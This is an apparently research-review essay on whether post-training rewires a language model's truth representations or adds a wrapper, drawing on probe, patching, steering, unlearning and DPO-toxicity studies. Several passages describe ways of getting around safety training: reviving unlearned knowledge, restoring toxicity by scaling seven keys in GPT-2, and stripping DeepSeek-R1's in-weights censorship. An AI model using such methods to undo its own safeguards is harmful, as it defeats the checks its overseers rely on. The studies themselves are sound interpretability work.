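# Does post-training change what a language model represents as true, or only what it says?

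## What would count as a changed representation and what as a wrapper

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Developers turn such a network into a chat assistant in two phases. During pre-training, they adjust its parameters until it predicts well how books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call the resulting network a base model. During post-training, developers adjust the same parameters further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable and inaccurate or harmful ones less so. This produces a chat model, which many developers release as an "instruct model".

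Base and chat models tend to answer differently on common misconceptions, which are false claims that many people believe and that therefore appear often in training text. GPT-3, a base model from 2020, warned of arthritis when asked about cracking one's knuckles a lot. A chat model will typically deny the connection. It is not obvious what changed in the network to produce the different answer. Post-training may have changed how the network encodes the claim about knuckles, so that it now encodes the claim as false. Or the encoding may have stayed the same, while the later computation that turns encodings into words changed to produce a different answer.

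### Why a base model repeats misconceptions

The knuckle question comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, on subjects including health, law and superstition. The paper uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high probability on the training text. Pre-training rewards predicting what people write, so when many people write the same falsehood, that falsehood is the correct prediction.

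Other errors have a different cause. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643), and nothing in the training objective favours that answer. A better predictor should make fewer errors of this kind and more imitative ones. The models of the time roughly fit this pattern. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on these versions, so odd phrasing is unlikely to explain the larger models' errors on the original questions.

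The best GPT-3 run was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant. The argument about the objective does not depend on that score. Those models are long obsolete, and the 58% does not measure how often GPT-3 was truthful on ordinary questions, because the team had discarded questions that it consistently got right.

The benchmark counts an answer such as "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so a chat model could raise its score a good deal by hedging. Changing the prompt, with every parameter fixed, also changed GPT-3's truthfulness substantially, but it hardly changed the share of answers that were both true and informative. These scores measure output, which can improve for reasons unrelated to how the network encodes a claim.

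In an analogy from Marks and colleagues, a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known this was false and wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it too, and the text would be the same either way. When a base model continues a forum thread about home remedies, its text is ambiguous in the same way, and someone who wants to know which case applies has to look at something other than the text.

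### Truth as a direction

To distinguish a changed representation from a wrapper, researchers can examine the network's activations. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called an activation, for each token. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to detect a property from activations, such as whether a statement is true.

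Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this for Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. They fed in short statements that nobody would dispute: that Baghdad is in China (false), that a given Spanish word means a given English one, that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. For each statement they took the activation over the closing full stop, at a middle layer. Then they averaged the activations of the true statements, averaged those of the false ones, and subtracted:

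θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁻ the mean activation of the false ones, and θ the truth direction. A new statement's item position is the dot product of its centred activation with θ. A high value puts the statement on the true side and a low value on the false side. A logistic function maps the item position to a probe score between 0 and 1.

Marks and Tegmark give evidence that θ does more than separate plausible text from implausible text. Negation can make the most probable sentence false. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Across their negated translation statements, the probability that the largest model assigned to a sentence correlated with its truth at −0.89. A probe for plausibility should do badly on such sets, and the probes they trained on likely and unlikely text did score below chance there.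 But probes they trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the two larger models.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of how a network trained only to predict text could develop a truth direction. True statements tend to occur alongside other true statements, and false alongside false, so a network can predict the rest of a text better if it tracks how accurate the text has been so far. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a line. Common misconceptions probably fit this mechanism poorly, because texts that are otherwise accurate repeat them too. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this inference, but it is a reason not to assume that a base model encodes the knuckle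 claim as false and merely writes that it is true.

### Whether the network uses the direction

A probe can read information that plays no part in the network's answer. Two interventions address this.

The first is patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and saved the activations. Then they reran the Chicago prompt repeatedly, swapping in one saved activation each time, and measured how far each swap shifted the model's prediction from FALSE towards TRUE. Swaps mattered at the city's name, the end of the statement and the final token of the prompt. The activations at the end of the statement seem to summarise the whole sentence, and Marks and Tegmark took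 their probe readings there. At the final token, the activations already decode into words like "true". The network is computing its answer by then, so a probe there would pick up the reply whether or not it also picked up the encoding behind it.

The second intervention is steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, and observing the output. On the scale Marks and Tegmark used, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the network labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction they computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making the model label false statements TRUE and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction from logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified about equally well. High accuracy is therefore a poor guide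 to whether the network relies on a direction. Marks and Tegmark also found, but could not explain, that a direction computed from merely likely and unlikely text steered the model fairly well, at 0.70 and 0.54.

The serious limitation for misconceptions is that simple statements of the kind Marks and Tegmark use cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", as they acknowledge. True claims about cities are also commonly believed, whereas the claim about cracked knuckles is commonly believed but false. If a probe on a base model puts the knuckle claim on the true side, the network may encode the claim as true, or θ may track what people generally accept, in which case the probe has correctly classified the claim as commonly believed. Any experiment that derives its truth direction from undisputed facts has the same problem.

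### Direction, item position and readout

Post-training could change the network in three ways. It could rotate the truth direction, so that true and false statements separate along a different line. It could keep the direction but move an individual claim along it. Or it could change neither and alter only the readout, the later computation that turns encodings into output. Researchers compare the truth directions of two models by computing θ in each and taking the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

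The table follows the claim "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" through the possibilities. All its numbers are invented.

| Network | Score from the probe trained on the base model | Score from a new probe trained on the chat model | Probability of asserting the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.80 | – | 0.70 |
| Chat model, only the readout changed | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Chat model, the item moved | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
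| Chat model, the direction turned | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The last column is the same for all three chat models, so we can't tell them apart by asking about knuckles in the ordinary way.

If only the readout changed, the network still represents the claim among the true statements but outputs that it is false. This is a wrapper, a small learned change that alters how the network uses or outputs what it already had and leaves the representation intact. If the item moved, the old probe still works and scores statements about cities as before, but it now places the claim among the falsehoods. If the direction turned, the old probe no longer works. It scores statements about knuckles and Baghdad alike near 0.5, and only the new probe can locate the claim. The last two cases count as rewiring, a change in the encoding itself.

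They are not equally interesting, though. A turned direction is evidence that the network encodes truth differently, but on its own it doesn't show which claims have switched between true and false. If the new probe in the bottom row had returned 0.80, the network would have changed how it encodes truth in general while still representing the knuckle claim as true, and the denial would have to come from the readout.

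A claim's score also needs to be compared with the scores of other statements, because post-training might shift all activations by a constant amount, which would raise or lower every score together. A fall from 0.80 to 0.15 shows that the model's representation of that claim in particular has changed only if the scores of ordinary true statements have not fallen with it.

### Why a preserved direction does not settle the matter

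Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of two model families and found highly similar truth directions in each pair. Each truth direction, θ, is an average over simple, unambiguous statements, mostly of the Baghdad kind. Post-training could move every common misconception from the true side to the false side without affecting that average, because the data need not include any of them. High cosine similarity makes the bottom row of the table unlikely, but it doesn't help us decide between the two rows above it.

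A model's representation of a single claim can move along a fixed direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3, a Google chat model, using yes-or-no questions about basic science and the model's identity. They then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness and tracked where the answers fell along the probe's direction. Answers to generic questions, such as whether sound can cross a vacuum, stayed roughly in place. For questions like "Do you experience qualia?" (whether the model has subjective experience), the factual and non-factual answers swapped sides. The model's parameters did not change during the conversation, so the experiment leaves open whether post-training also moves claims this way.

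In an earlier step of the same work, Lampinen and colleagues computed a direction without special precautions, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything in reverse. Ordinary science facts flipped along the direction. The researchers suspected that the direction tracked something closer to "the answer expected here" than to factuality, and that the two had coincided because post-training rewards factual answers. They retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included and used the new version for the consciousness experiment. The same problem could affect the table and any other comparison of base and chat models. If a probe partly measures the answer the model is about to give, a network in which only the readout has changed will produce a score of 0.15, and a wrapper will look like a changed representation.

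The opposite mistake is to conclude from a gap between probe and output that the network has hidden knowledge. Stephen Casper warned against this in a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, a paper he co-wrote. In a typical result, a model answers 70% of questions correctly and a probe on its activations reaches 75%. *Cognitive Dissonance* plotted the probe's probability against the output's for each question. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were uncommon; usually one of the two was unsure. The probe did better largely because it had been trained on many labelled examples and the model on none, and its lead vanished once the model was trained on the same examples. A wrapper around the knuckle claim should look like the second row of the table, with 0.79 against 0.05 on that item, which is much stronger evidence than a difference of averages over a dataset.

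### The two positions

Some researchers hold that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what pre-training has put in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) concluded, chiefly from small models on synthetic tasks, that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying capabilities and typically adds a minimal transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. They count a network as having a capability if a linear readout from some layer gives the right result, whatever the network finally outputs, so a capability can survive intact in a model that never displays it.

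A broader version is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) quote the 2023 formulation by Zhou and co-authors, that "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", with alignment teaching the model which formats to use. Critics, including Raghavendra and co-authors in 2024 and Lambert in 2025, replied that performance on many tasks keeps rising through extensive post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to make the dispute measurable by using the length of the shortest program that, given the model, reaches a certain score on a task. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a base model typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training greatly reduced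 that length.

Their tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the results don't bear directly on misconceptions. The measure also couldn't distinguish a changed representation from a wrapper, because moving one claim from the true side to the false side might take very little information, and so might training the readout to deny it.

Marks and colleagues describe a related view, common among some developers, that post-training mainly elicits abilities the base model already had. They say the extent to which this is true is very poorly understood, and they cite evidence on both sides. Models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training data, but small models seem to acquire real skill at chess puzzles through fine-tuning. They think post-training can probably teach some abilities from scratch, so the case for the view may weaken as developers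 do more post-training.

Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, takes the other position. In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), he rejects the idea that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are removable filters on a neutral core. He argues that both procedures update the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and that they produce a different policy. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights that avoids certain political subjects. Part of the censorship comes from filters on the company's servers, and the rest is in the weights. Outside groups have reduced the part in the weights by further fine-tuning or by editing the parameters most associated with it, largely without loss on other benchmarks. Lin concludes that the censorship is neither superficial nor a fixed property of the model.

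Both camps can accept that post-training changes the weights, since a wrapper in the sense of Jain and colleagues is itself a change to the weights. They disagree about how deep the change goes. The DeepSeek editing results fit the wrapper view fairly well, because a behaviour that others can largely remove while benchmark performance holds up looks like an addition to what was there. The two views are not equally easy to test on a given misconception. Extended to the knuckle claim, the wrapper view predicts that the probe score stays near 0.80 while the answer changes, whereas the other view, as Lin states it, is compatible with every row of the table.

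## Fine-tuned counting models that keep their old ability

Jain and colleagues drew most of their evidence for wrappers from small networks that count letters. It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has removed anything from a commercial language model, because nobody has a complete list of what the model could do before. Experimenters choose which ability a counting network learns first, so they can check for it after further training.

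The researchers considered three things that fine-tuning might do to an unwanted ability. It might delete the ability, add a small transformation such as a negation on top of it, or strengthen a different ability that the network already had. Any of the three could lead a chat model to deny that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

### Capabilities and wrapped capabilities

Jain and colleagues treat each input x as a pair. One part, xᵢ, identifies the task, and the other, x_d, holds the data. In "count the a's in bacca", the instruction is xᵢ and the string is x_d. A capability is a function f that takes the data to the right answer, here 2. A network M has the capability if, for every input in the relevant domain, there is a layer l at which

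Read_l(M(x)) = f(x_d)

where Read_l is a linear readout from that layer. The domain matters because abilities have limits: an 8-bit adder can add, although it overflows on larger numbers.

Fine-tuning can build on f by learning a function g that takes f's output as its input, so the network computes g(f(x_d)), written g ∘ f. If g ∘ f is right on every input of the new task, f is "strongly relevant" to that task. If it is right on the fine-tuning examples but fails elsewhere, f is "weakly relevant". In the weak case, the paper formally defines g as a wrapper and g ∘ f as a wrapped capability. Jain and colleagues could often trace the wrapper to particular neurons or layers in the later half of the network. If the network performs the old task again after they remove g or train the network to forget it, they call the capability "revived".

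### Counting b by counting a

In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a transformer with about three million parameters from scratch on strings of a's, b's and c's from an artificial grammar. Tokens at the start of each string specified a task and usually a letter, for example counting the a's in the last 40 positions. Pre-training covered five families of counting and locating tasks. The team then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps only on counting b's.

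They varied how often the pre-training tasks named b. In one version, 99.9% of the letters named were a and 0.1% were b, and after pre-training the network counted a with 100% accuracy and b with 27%. In another, the shares for a, b and c were 50%, 30% and 20%, and the network counted both a and b almost perfectly before fine-tuning.

They also planted a correlation by making b occur exactly once more than a in a chosen share of the fine-tuning strings. For a string with nine a's and ten b's, the right answer is 10, and the network can reach it by counting the a's as before and adding one, so f returns 9 and g(n) = n + 1. For a string with nine a's and four b's, this shortcut still returns 10, but the right answer is 4. Test strings without the correlation therefore show whether the network learned to count b's or only to adjust its old count.

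The table shows accuracies after fine-tuning the network that had rarely counted b, at a medium learning rate (the learning rate sets the size of each parameter update).

| Fine-tuning strings with the correlation | Counting b, correlation present | Counting b, correlation absent | Counting a, correlation absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 79.7% | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 11.6% |
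| 80% | 99.7% | 85.7% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 17.5% |

The network in the bottom row seems to count b very well when the correlation is present, but it gets nothing right when the correlation is absent. Networks relied on the shortcut much less when it failed on even a fifth of the training strings. Already knowing how to count b did not fully protect a network from learning the shortcut. The network that could count b almost perfectly before fine-tuning fell to 19.6% accuracy on ordinary strings when every fine-tuning string had the correlation.

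Every one of these networks counted a's perfectly before fine-tuning, but the last column shows that none got more than 18% right afterward. Their outputs alone would suggest that fine-tuning had destroyed the old ability.

### Four tests for the old count

Jain and colleagues first tried pruning, which sets selected parts of a network to zero. They used gradients on the old task to choose the neurons whose removal should most improve performance on it. When the old capability was weakly relevant and the learning rate was small, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the counting of a, and accuracy on b fell correspondingly. Choosing the neurons required labelled examples of the old task. Even so, although deleting a few neurons can remove something that blocks an existing ability, it is hard to see how it could create the ability to count letters.

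Jain and colleagues also trained linear probes on the output of each of the network's six blocks. In most settings, the probes recovered the number of a's at each block about as well as they did before fine-tuning. The test strings did not contain the correlation, so a probe could not score well by reading the number of b's and subtracting one. But the team trained new probes for each network, so the result shows that the count was still linearly readable, not that it lay along the same direction. A network whose truth direction had changed would pass the equivalent test for misconceptions, even though that change is a form of rewiring.

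The third test, which they introduced, is reverse fine-tuning. They trained the network that had learned to count b to count a again, at a learning rate below the one used for fine-tuning. If the ability comes back after very little training, the fine-tuning probably did not remove it. The old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps where it was strongly relevant, and after about 3,000 where it was weakly relevant. The baseline network, which had first learned to count b and then had to learn to count a, needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate.

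That baseline is hard to beat, since a network that counts b probably has much of what it needs to count a. Still, in the weakly relevant case, where the wrapper is supposed to form, revival took only a third fewer steps than the baseline. Pruning is better evidence for wrappers in that case than revival is.

For the fourth test, which used English text, Jain and colleagues trained models with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with instructions such as "include a twist". The researchers then tried to remove the models' ability to write twists. In one method, they filtered out every story with a twist. In another, they also attached the twist instruction to stories that had none, so that the model learned to ignore it. As a control, they pre-trained a model on data with no twist stories.

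After fine-tuning with the mislabelled instructions at the medium learning rate, 12% of the model's stories had a twist, the same as for the control. The team then trained both models on twist stories. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%. The control caught up by 3,000 steps, but its loss on twist stories never got as low. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that few stories were sampled, and the automatic twist classifier was 92% accurate. The loss curves are more reliable because they don't depend on that classifier.

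Probes trained to detect whether a story contained a twist also did almost as well after fine-tuning as before, at least at the lower learning rate. They tested whether the model recognized a twist in an existing story, which it could still do even if it had lost the ability to invent one.

### Where the old ability does suffer

Whether the old ability survives depends on the learning rate. At the medium rate, the probes lost accuracy on the old count when the capability was only weakly relevant. At the largest rate, they lost more accuracy, but reverse fine-tuning could still restore the count in these networks.

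Jain and colleagues also used Tracr, a tool that converts a written program directly into the weights of a transformer, to build a counter whose workings they knew exactly. After fine-tuning at small and medium learning rates, the counter typically still attended to the a's. After fine-tuning at the largest rate, its old ability did not come back. A second Tracr network sorted letters and picked out the fifth largest, and fine-tuning at three of the four learning rates damaged the sorting stage. Jain and colleagues limit their claim to learning rates one to three orders of magnitude below those of pre-training, and these failures are a good reason to take that limit seriously.

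Later work fits this pattern. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) distinguishes spurious forgetting, in which the representations survive but are no longer aligned with the output, from true forgetting, in which the knowledge itself is lost. It associates true forgetting with high learning rates, many passes over the new data, and new data that differs greatly from the old.

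Losses of performance are common. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), 13 of 14 combinations of model and fine-tuning task led to a collapse on at least one benchmark. Medical training, for instance, made a four-billion-parameter Qwen model much worse at mathematics. A collapse in output does not refute Jain and colleagues, given how they define a capability. *HyperRepair* (2026) suggests that much of the old ability often survives. Its method freezes the fine-tuned model and attaches a small corrective network. This brought the average score on general benchmarks back to 93.4% of the base models' level and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average score in the specialised domain. The corrective network could be supplying some of the missing skill, so this is weaker evidence than the deletion of 15 neurons.

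### From counting to facts

An experiment in the paper's appendix is closer to the case of a chat model that denies the knuckle claim, because it changed the network's answer to an old question instead of teaching it to answer a new one, as the main experiment did. Jain and colleagues trained networks to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning restored the correct answer about as quickly as in the main experiment, and in most settings probes could still read the true number of a's.

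Another appendix experiment gave the network several instruction tokens that all meant "count". After fine-tuning with one of them, the network failed to count a when that token came first. It still counted a perfectly with the other tokens if b had been common in pre-training. A chat model that rejects a misconception in a dialogue but repeats it in another format would be behaving similarly.

The analogy is still imperfect, because counting is a procedure that the network applies to any number of new strings. The knuckle claim is more like a stored association between a habit and a disease, and training might overwrite one such association without changing anything else.

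Because of the planted correlation, the network also needed the number of a's in order to add one to it, so fine-tuning rewarded keeping f. Training a model to answer truthfully creates no such constant relation between old answers and new ones. A wrapper that reversed all the network's verdicts would correct the knuckle claim but would also make the model deny that Paris is in France. The wrapper would have to apply only to misconceptions, which requires some internal signal that a claim is a popular myth. A base model may well have one, since it was presumably trained on many articles debunking myths. But if a chat model answered by drawing on those articles, fine-tuning would have strengthened an existing ability, which is the third possibility Jain and colleagues began with, and there would be no need to posit a wrapper on the myth.

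Reverse fine-tuning is also harder to interpret for a single fact. If a model regains its old counting ability on strings that were not in the retraining data, it must have kept some of that ability. But retraining a chat model on "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" would just teach it to say so. The equivalent test is to retrain the model on some facts and check whether others return.

Researchers have run this test in studies of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), retraining on some of the removed facts brought back others that were not in the retraining data. But with two of the unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the random birthdays that the model had learned only through fine-tuning. Citing Jain and colleagues, the paper suggests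 that this is because changes made by fine-tuning may be superficial and easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, similarly argues that invented facts added by fine-tuning are relatively isolated, while pre-trained knowledge may be deeply entangled with the model's other knowledge. Models learn common misconceptions during pre-training, so if either paper is right, these should be among the more persistent things a model learns.

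Knowledge can disappear from a model's output faster than from its network. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which accuracy on a first task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a second. The researchers then briefly retrained each checkpoint on the first task, reasoning that this could not help with test items the model no longer knew. After this retraining, accuracy was near 100% for checkpoints from those 150 steps and 96% for the final checkpoint.

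*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that recovering knowledge by retraining produces a different model and so reveals little about the one under examination. It therefore changes only the prompt. Its method finds the keywords that mattered most when the original model answered correctly, then emphasises them in the question to the unlearned model. This recovered about twice as much "unlearned" knowledge as sampling random variations of the model's answers. Another way to address the objection is to use a control like the one for TinyStories. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with models retrained without the target content. Fine-tuning on harmless data tends to bring the content back in the unlearned models, but ideally not in the retrained ones.

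So suppressed abilities other than counting can also survive, and so can associations. But a network could stop encoding a misconception as true and still keep the association as something people say, just as someone who no longer believes that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis can still recite the claim. If retraining on other myths made a chat model assert this one again, that would show that the association was still there, but not that the network had been encoding the claim as true all along.

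### Toxicity in GPT-2

The early evidence from a model pre-trained on ordinary text concerned toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations and a frozen copy of the original model as reference, and makes the preferred continuation more probable relative to the other.

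Their account turns on the feed-forward part of each layer, which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the activation x:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each value vector vᵢ pushes the output towards certain words. Its weight is a non-linear function σ of how well x matches the corresponding key vector kᵢ. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for value vectors that pointed the same way as the probe. Several of them promoted swear words and insults.

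DPO cut the model's toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic value vectors hardly changed, and nearly every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the activations away from the toxic keys, so the toxic vectors fired less. Multiplying just seven of those keys by ten raised toxicity back to 0.458 with no loss of fluency.

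This resembles a wrapper in that the old mechanism remained available, but the offset in GPT-2 was spread over many layers, whereas the change in the counting networks was often localised in later layers. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the difference arises because DPO penalises departures from the original model and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

Later evidence weakens part of their explanation. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They set the activations of the toxic neurons in each original model to their average values after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons were the main mechanism, this should have reproduced most of the reduction in toxicity. It reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction, with the highest figure in GPT-2. DPO had shifted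 activations across all the feed-forward neurons. Roughly half of them then contributed less to the toxicity direction, and the rest contributed more. Lee and colleagues' seven keys still show that the model could produce toxic text, but multiplying a key by ten is a large change that does not necessarily reverse what DPO did.

The near-identical parameters also call for caution, because whole activations can look undisturbed while particular features, perhaps including the encoding of one misconception, change a good deal. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on four separate tasks and compared activations before and after. Their cosine similarity stayed at 0.96 or higher. Chopra then re-expressed the same activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few interpretable features.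 After training on logical inference, the similarity at a late layer was only 0.557 in this form. Some of the drop may reflect a worse fit, since the autoencoder had been fitted to the model before this fine-tuning, and the starting model was already a chat model.

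## Truth probes and patches moved between base and chat models

One way to test whether two networks encode something the same way is to take a part from one and use it in the other. This is practical with a base model and its chat model because the chat model starts as a copy of the base model, so the numbers in their activations may still play the same roles. Du and colleagues moved both activations and truth probes between base and chat models.

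They used two model families, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. In each family, they compared the base model with the developer's instruct model and with a checkpoint whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example replies. Other groups had produced the SFT checkpoints using versions of Tulu, a public collection of instructions and replies.

### Patching a true statement into a false one

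The researchers first patched within each model separately. They used pairs of statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The prompt contained two true and two false examples with labels, then one of the statements and the words "This statement is:". As Marks and Tegmark had done with Toronto and Chicago, they patched activations from the true version into the false one. For each layer l and token i, they recorded

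M(l, i) = log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

A high value means that this activation alone was enough to push the answer towards TRUE. Averaging over all the pairs in a dataset gives a map with a row for each layer and a column for each token. The influential activations were consistently at the subject (Paris), the object (France) and the last token of the prompt.

Du and colleagues call these places knowledge-storage locations. The name is a little misleading, because a patch shows where information that affects the answer passes through, while the association between Paris and France is stored in the parameters.

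The maps of the base and instruct models looked almost the same. Across seven datasets, their correlation ranged from 0.98 to 0.998 for Llama, and the range for Mistral was nearly identical. The SFT checkpoints also matched their base models closely, except on negated Spanish translations for Mistral, where the correlation was −0.08. Mistral's SFT checkpoint gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on false statements there, so almost any patch appeared to work.

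Most of these statements had no particular connection to post-training, so the researchers also built a dataset from the Tulu data. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted 100 facts from it and altered each to make a false version, such as "Albert Einstein developed the theory of evolution". The sentences varied in length, so the maps had only three columns, for the tokens that differed within a pair, the last token, and the average of everything else. The correlations on this dataset were above 0.99.

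### What thresholding does to the correlation

These correlations are less impressive than they look because Du and colleagues computed them on maps they had simplified for readability. They divided the range of each map into 20 equal bins, set everything in the lower ten to zero, and assigned the upper ten the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Roughly, any patch less than half as effective as the best one counts as having no effect.

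Thresholding can raise a correlation a good deal. Suppose a tenth of the cells score 0.85 in both models' maps, and the rest vary randomly and independently between 0 and 0.4. The correlation of the raw maps is about 0.76. After thresholding, it is exactly 1, because all the cells that differed are now zero in both maps.

Ignoring the weak cells is reasonable when looking for the strongest effects, since much of the variation among weak cells may be noise. But if post-training had added a second, weaker site that influences the answer, neither map would show it. The strong cells also don't match exactly between the base and instruct maps. For each Llama dataset, the largest difference at any one cell was between 0.2 and 0.5 on the new scale. For comparisons between numbers ("x is smaller than y"), a difference of 0.5 occurred at the subject or object.

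Du and colleagues compared maps only within a model family, so there is also no baseline for how strongly the maps of unrelated models correlate. Llama's and Mistral's maps would presumably correlate too, since both families showed the same pattern of subject, object and last token even though different companies pre-trained them. So part of the agreement between a base model and its chat model probably comes from how networks of this type process short sentences, whatever their training history.

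### Patching from one model into the other

Patching between models is a stricter test because it depends on what an activation contains as well as where it is. Du and colleagues saved activations in one model and inserted them into the other. Base activations almost always moved the post-trained model's answer on the false statement towards TRUE. Activations from the post-trained model often failed to do this in the base model. Du and colleagues published these results as heat maps without success rates, so we can't be more precise than "almost always" and "often".

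They concluded that the base model's representations of knowledge still work after post-training, but that post-training also develops new ones. The failed patches are more informative than the successful ones about whether post-training changes only what a model says. If post-training had changed only the late layers that turn an encoding into an answer, the two models would compute identical activations at every earlier layer. Patching the chat model's activations into the base model would then have the same effect as patching in the base model's own. Since patches within the base model worked, the failures mean that something in the chat model's activations must have been different.

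This argument applies only to layers before the supposed wrapper begins. A patch from a late layer might fail because the wrapper had already acted on the activation. The result is also much stronger evidence against a wrapper confined to the end of the network than against the kind of change Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2, where many small adjustments added up to an offset. Such an offset would change activations from the early layers onward, even if everything the base model had encoded was still there.

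The stage of post-training may also matter. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* found that supervised fine-tuning quickly introduces many highly specialised features, whereas reinforcement learning makes more limited changes and largely preserves the base model's representations. If this also holds for Llama and Mistral, most of the new features should already be present in the SFT checkpoints. Du and colleagues also patched between these checkpoints and the base models, but they don't quantify whether the failures were more common there than with the instruct models.

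### Moving the truth probe

Du and colleagues computed truth directions the same way as Marks and Tegmark. They learned each direction from five datasets and tested it on a sixth, so a probe that had only picked up some peculiarity of sentences about cities would do badly.

They also used the direction to steer the models, over several layers at once. For false statements, they measured the effect as

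(P′ − P) / (1 − P)

where P is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) before steering and P′ is the same average afterward. If steering moves the average from −0.9 to 0.8, for example, the effect is 1.7/1.9, or 0.89. An effect of 1 means that the model labels the false statements TRUE with complete confidence. For true statements, they used the mirror image of this formula.

The table gives results for the Llama instruct model on five of the six datasets.

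| Test statements | Accuracy, chat model's own probe | Accuracy, base model's probe | Steering effect, chat model's own direction | Steering effect, base model's direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities and countries | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
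| Scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's probe did better than the chat model's own on three of the six datasets and worse on the other three. The base direction also steered the chat model about as well as the chat model's own direction. In one example, steering with the base direction changed the model's label for "The city of Paris is in France" from TRUE to FALSE, each with a probability of 1.00. The results for Mistral's instruct model were similar.

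If post-training had turned the truth direction by a large angle, the base probe would have scored near 50% on these activations. A large turn therefore looks unlikely for statements of this kind, at least in the models included in the results. Du and colleagues left out the Mistral SFT checkpoint because it scored no better than guessing in the probe experiment. This is odd, since they report that the same checkpoint did well on nearly all the datasets in the patching experiment, including the one about cities. They don't explain the discrepancy. A post-trained model that can label statements correctly but on which a truth probe fails would be an interesting exception, so it's a pity they didn't examine this one further.

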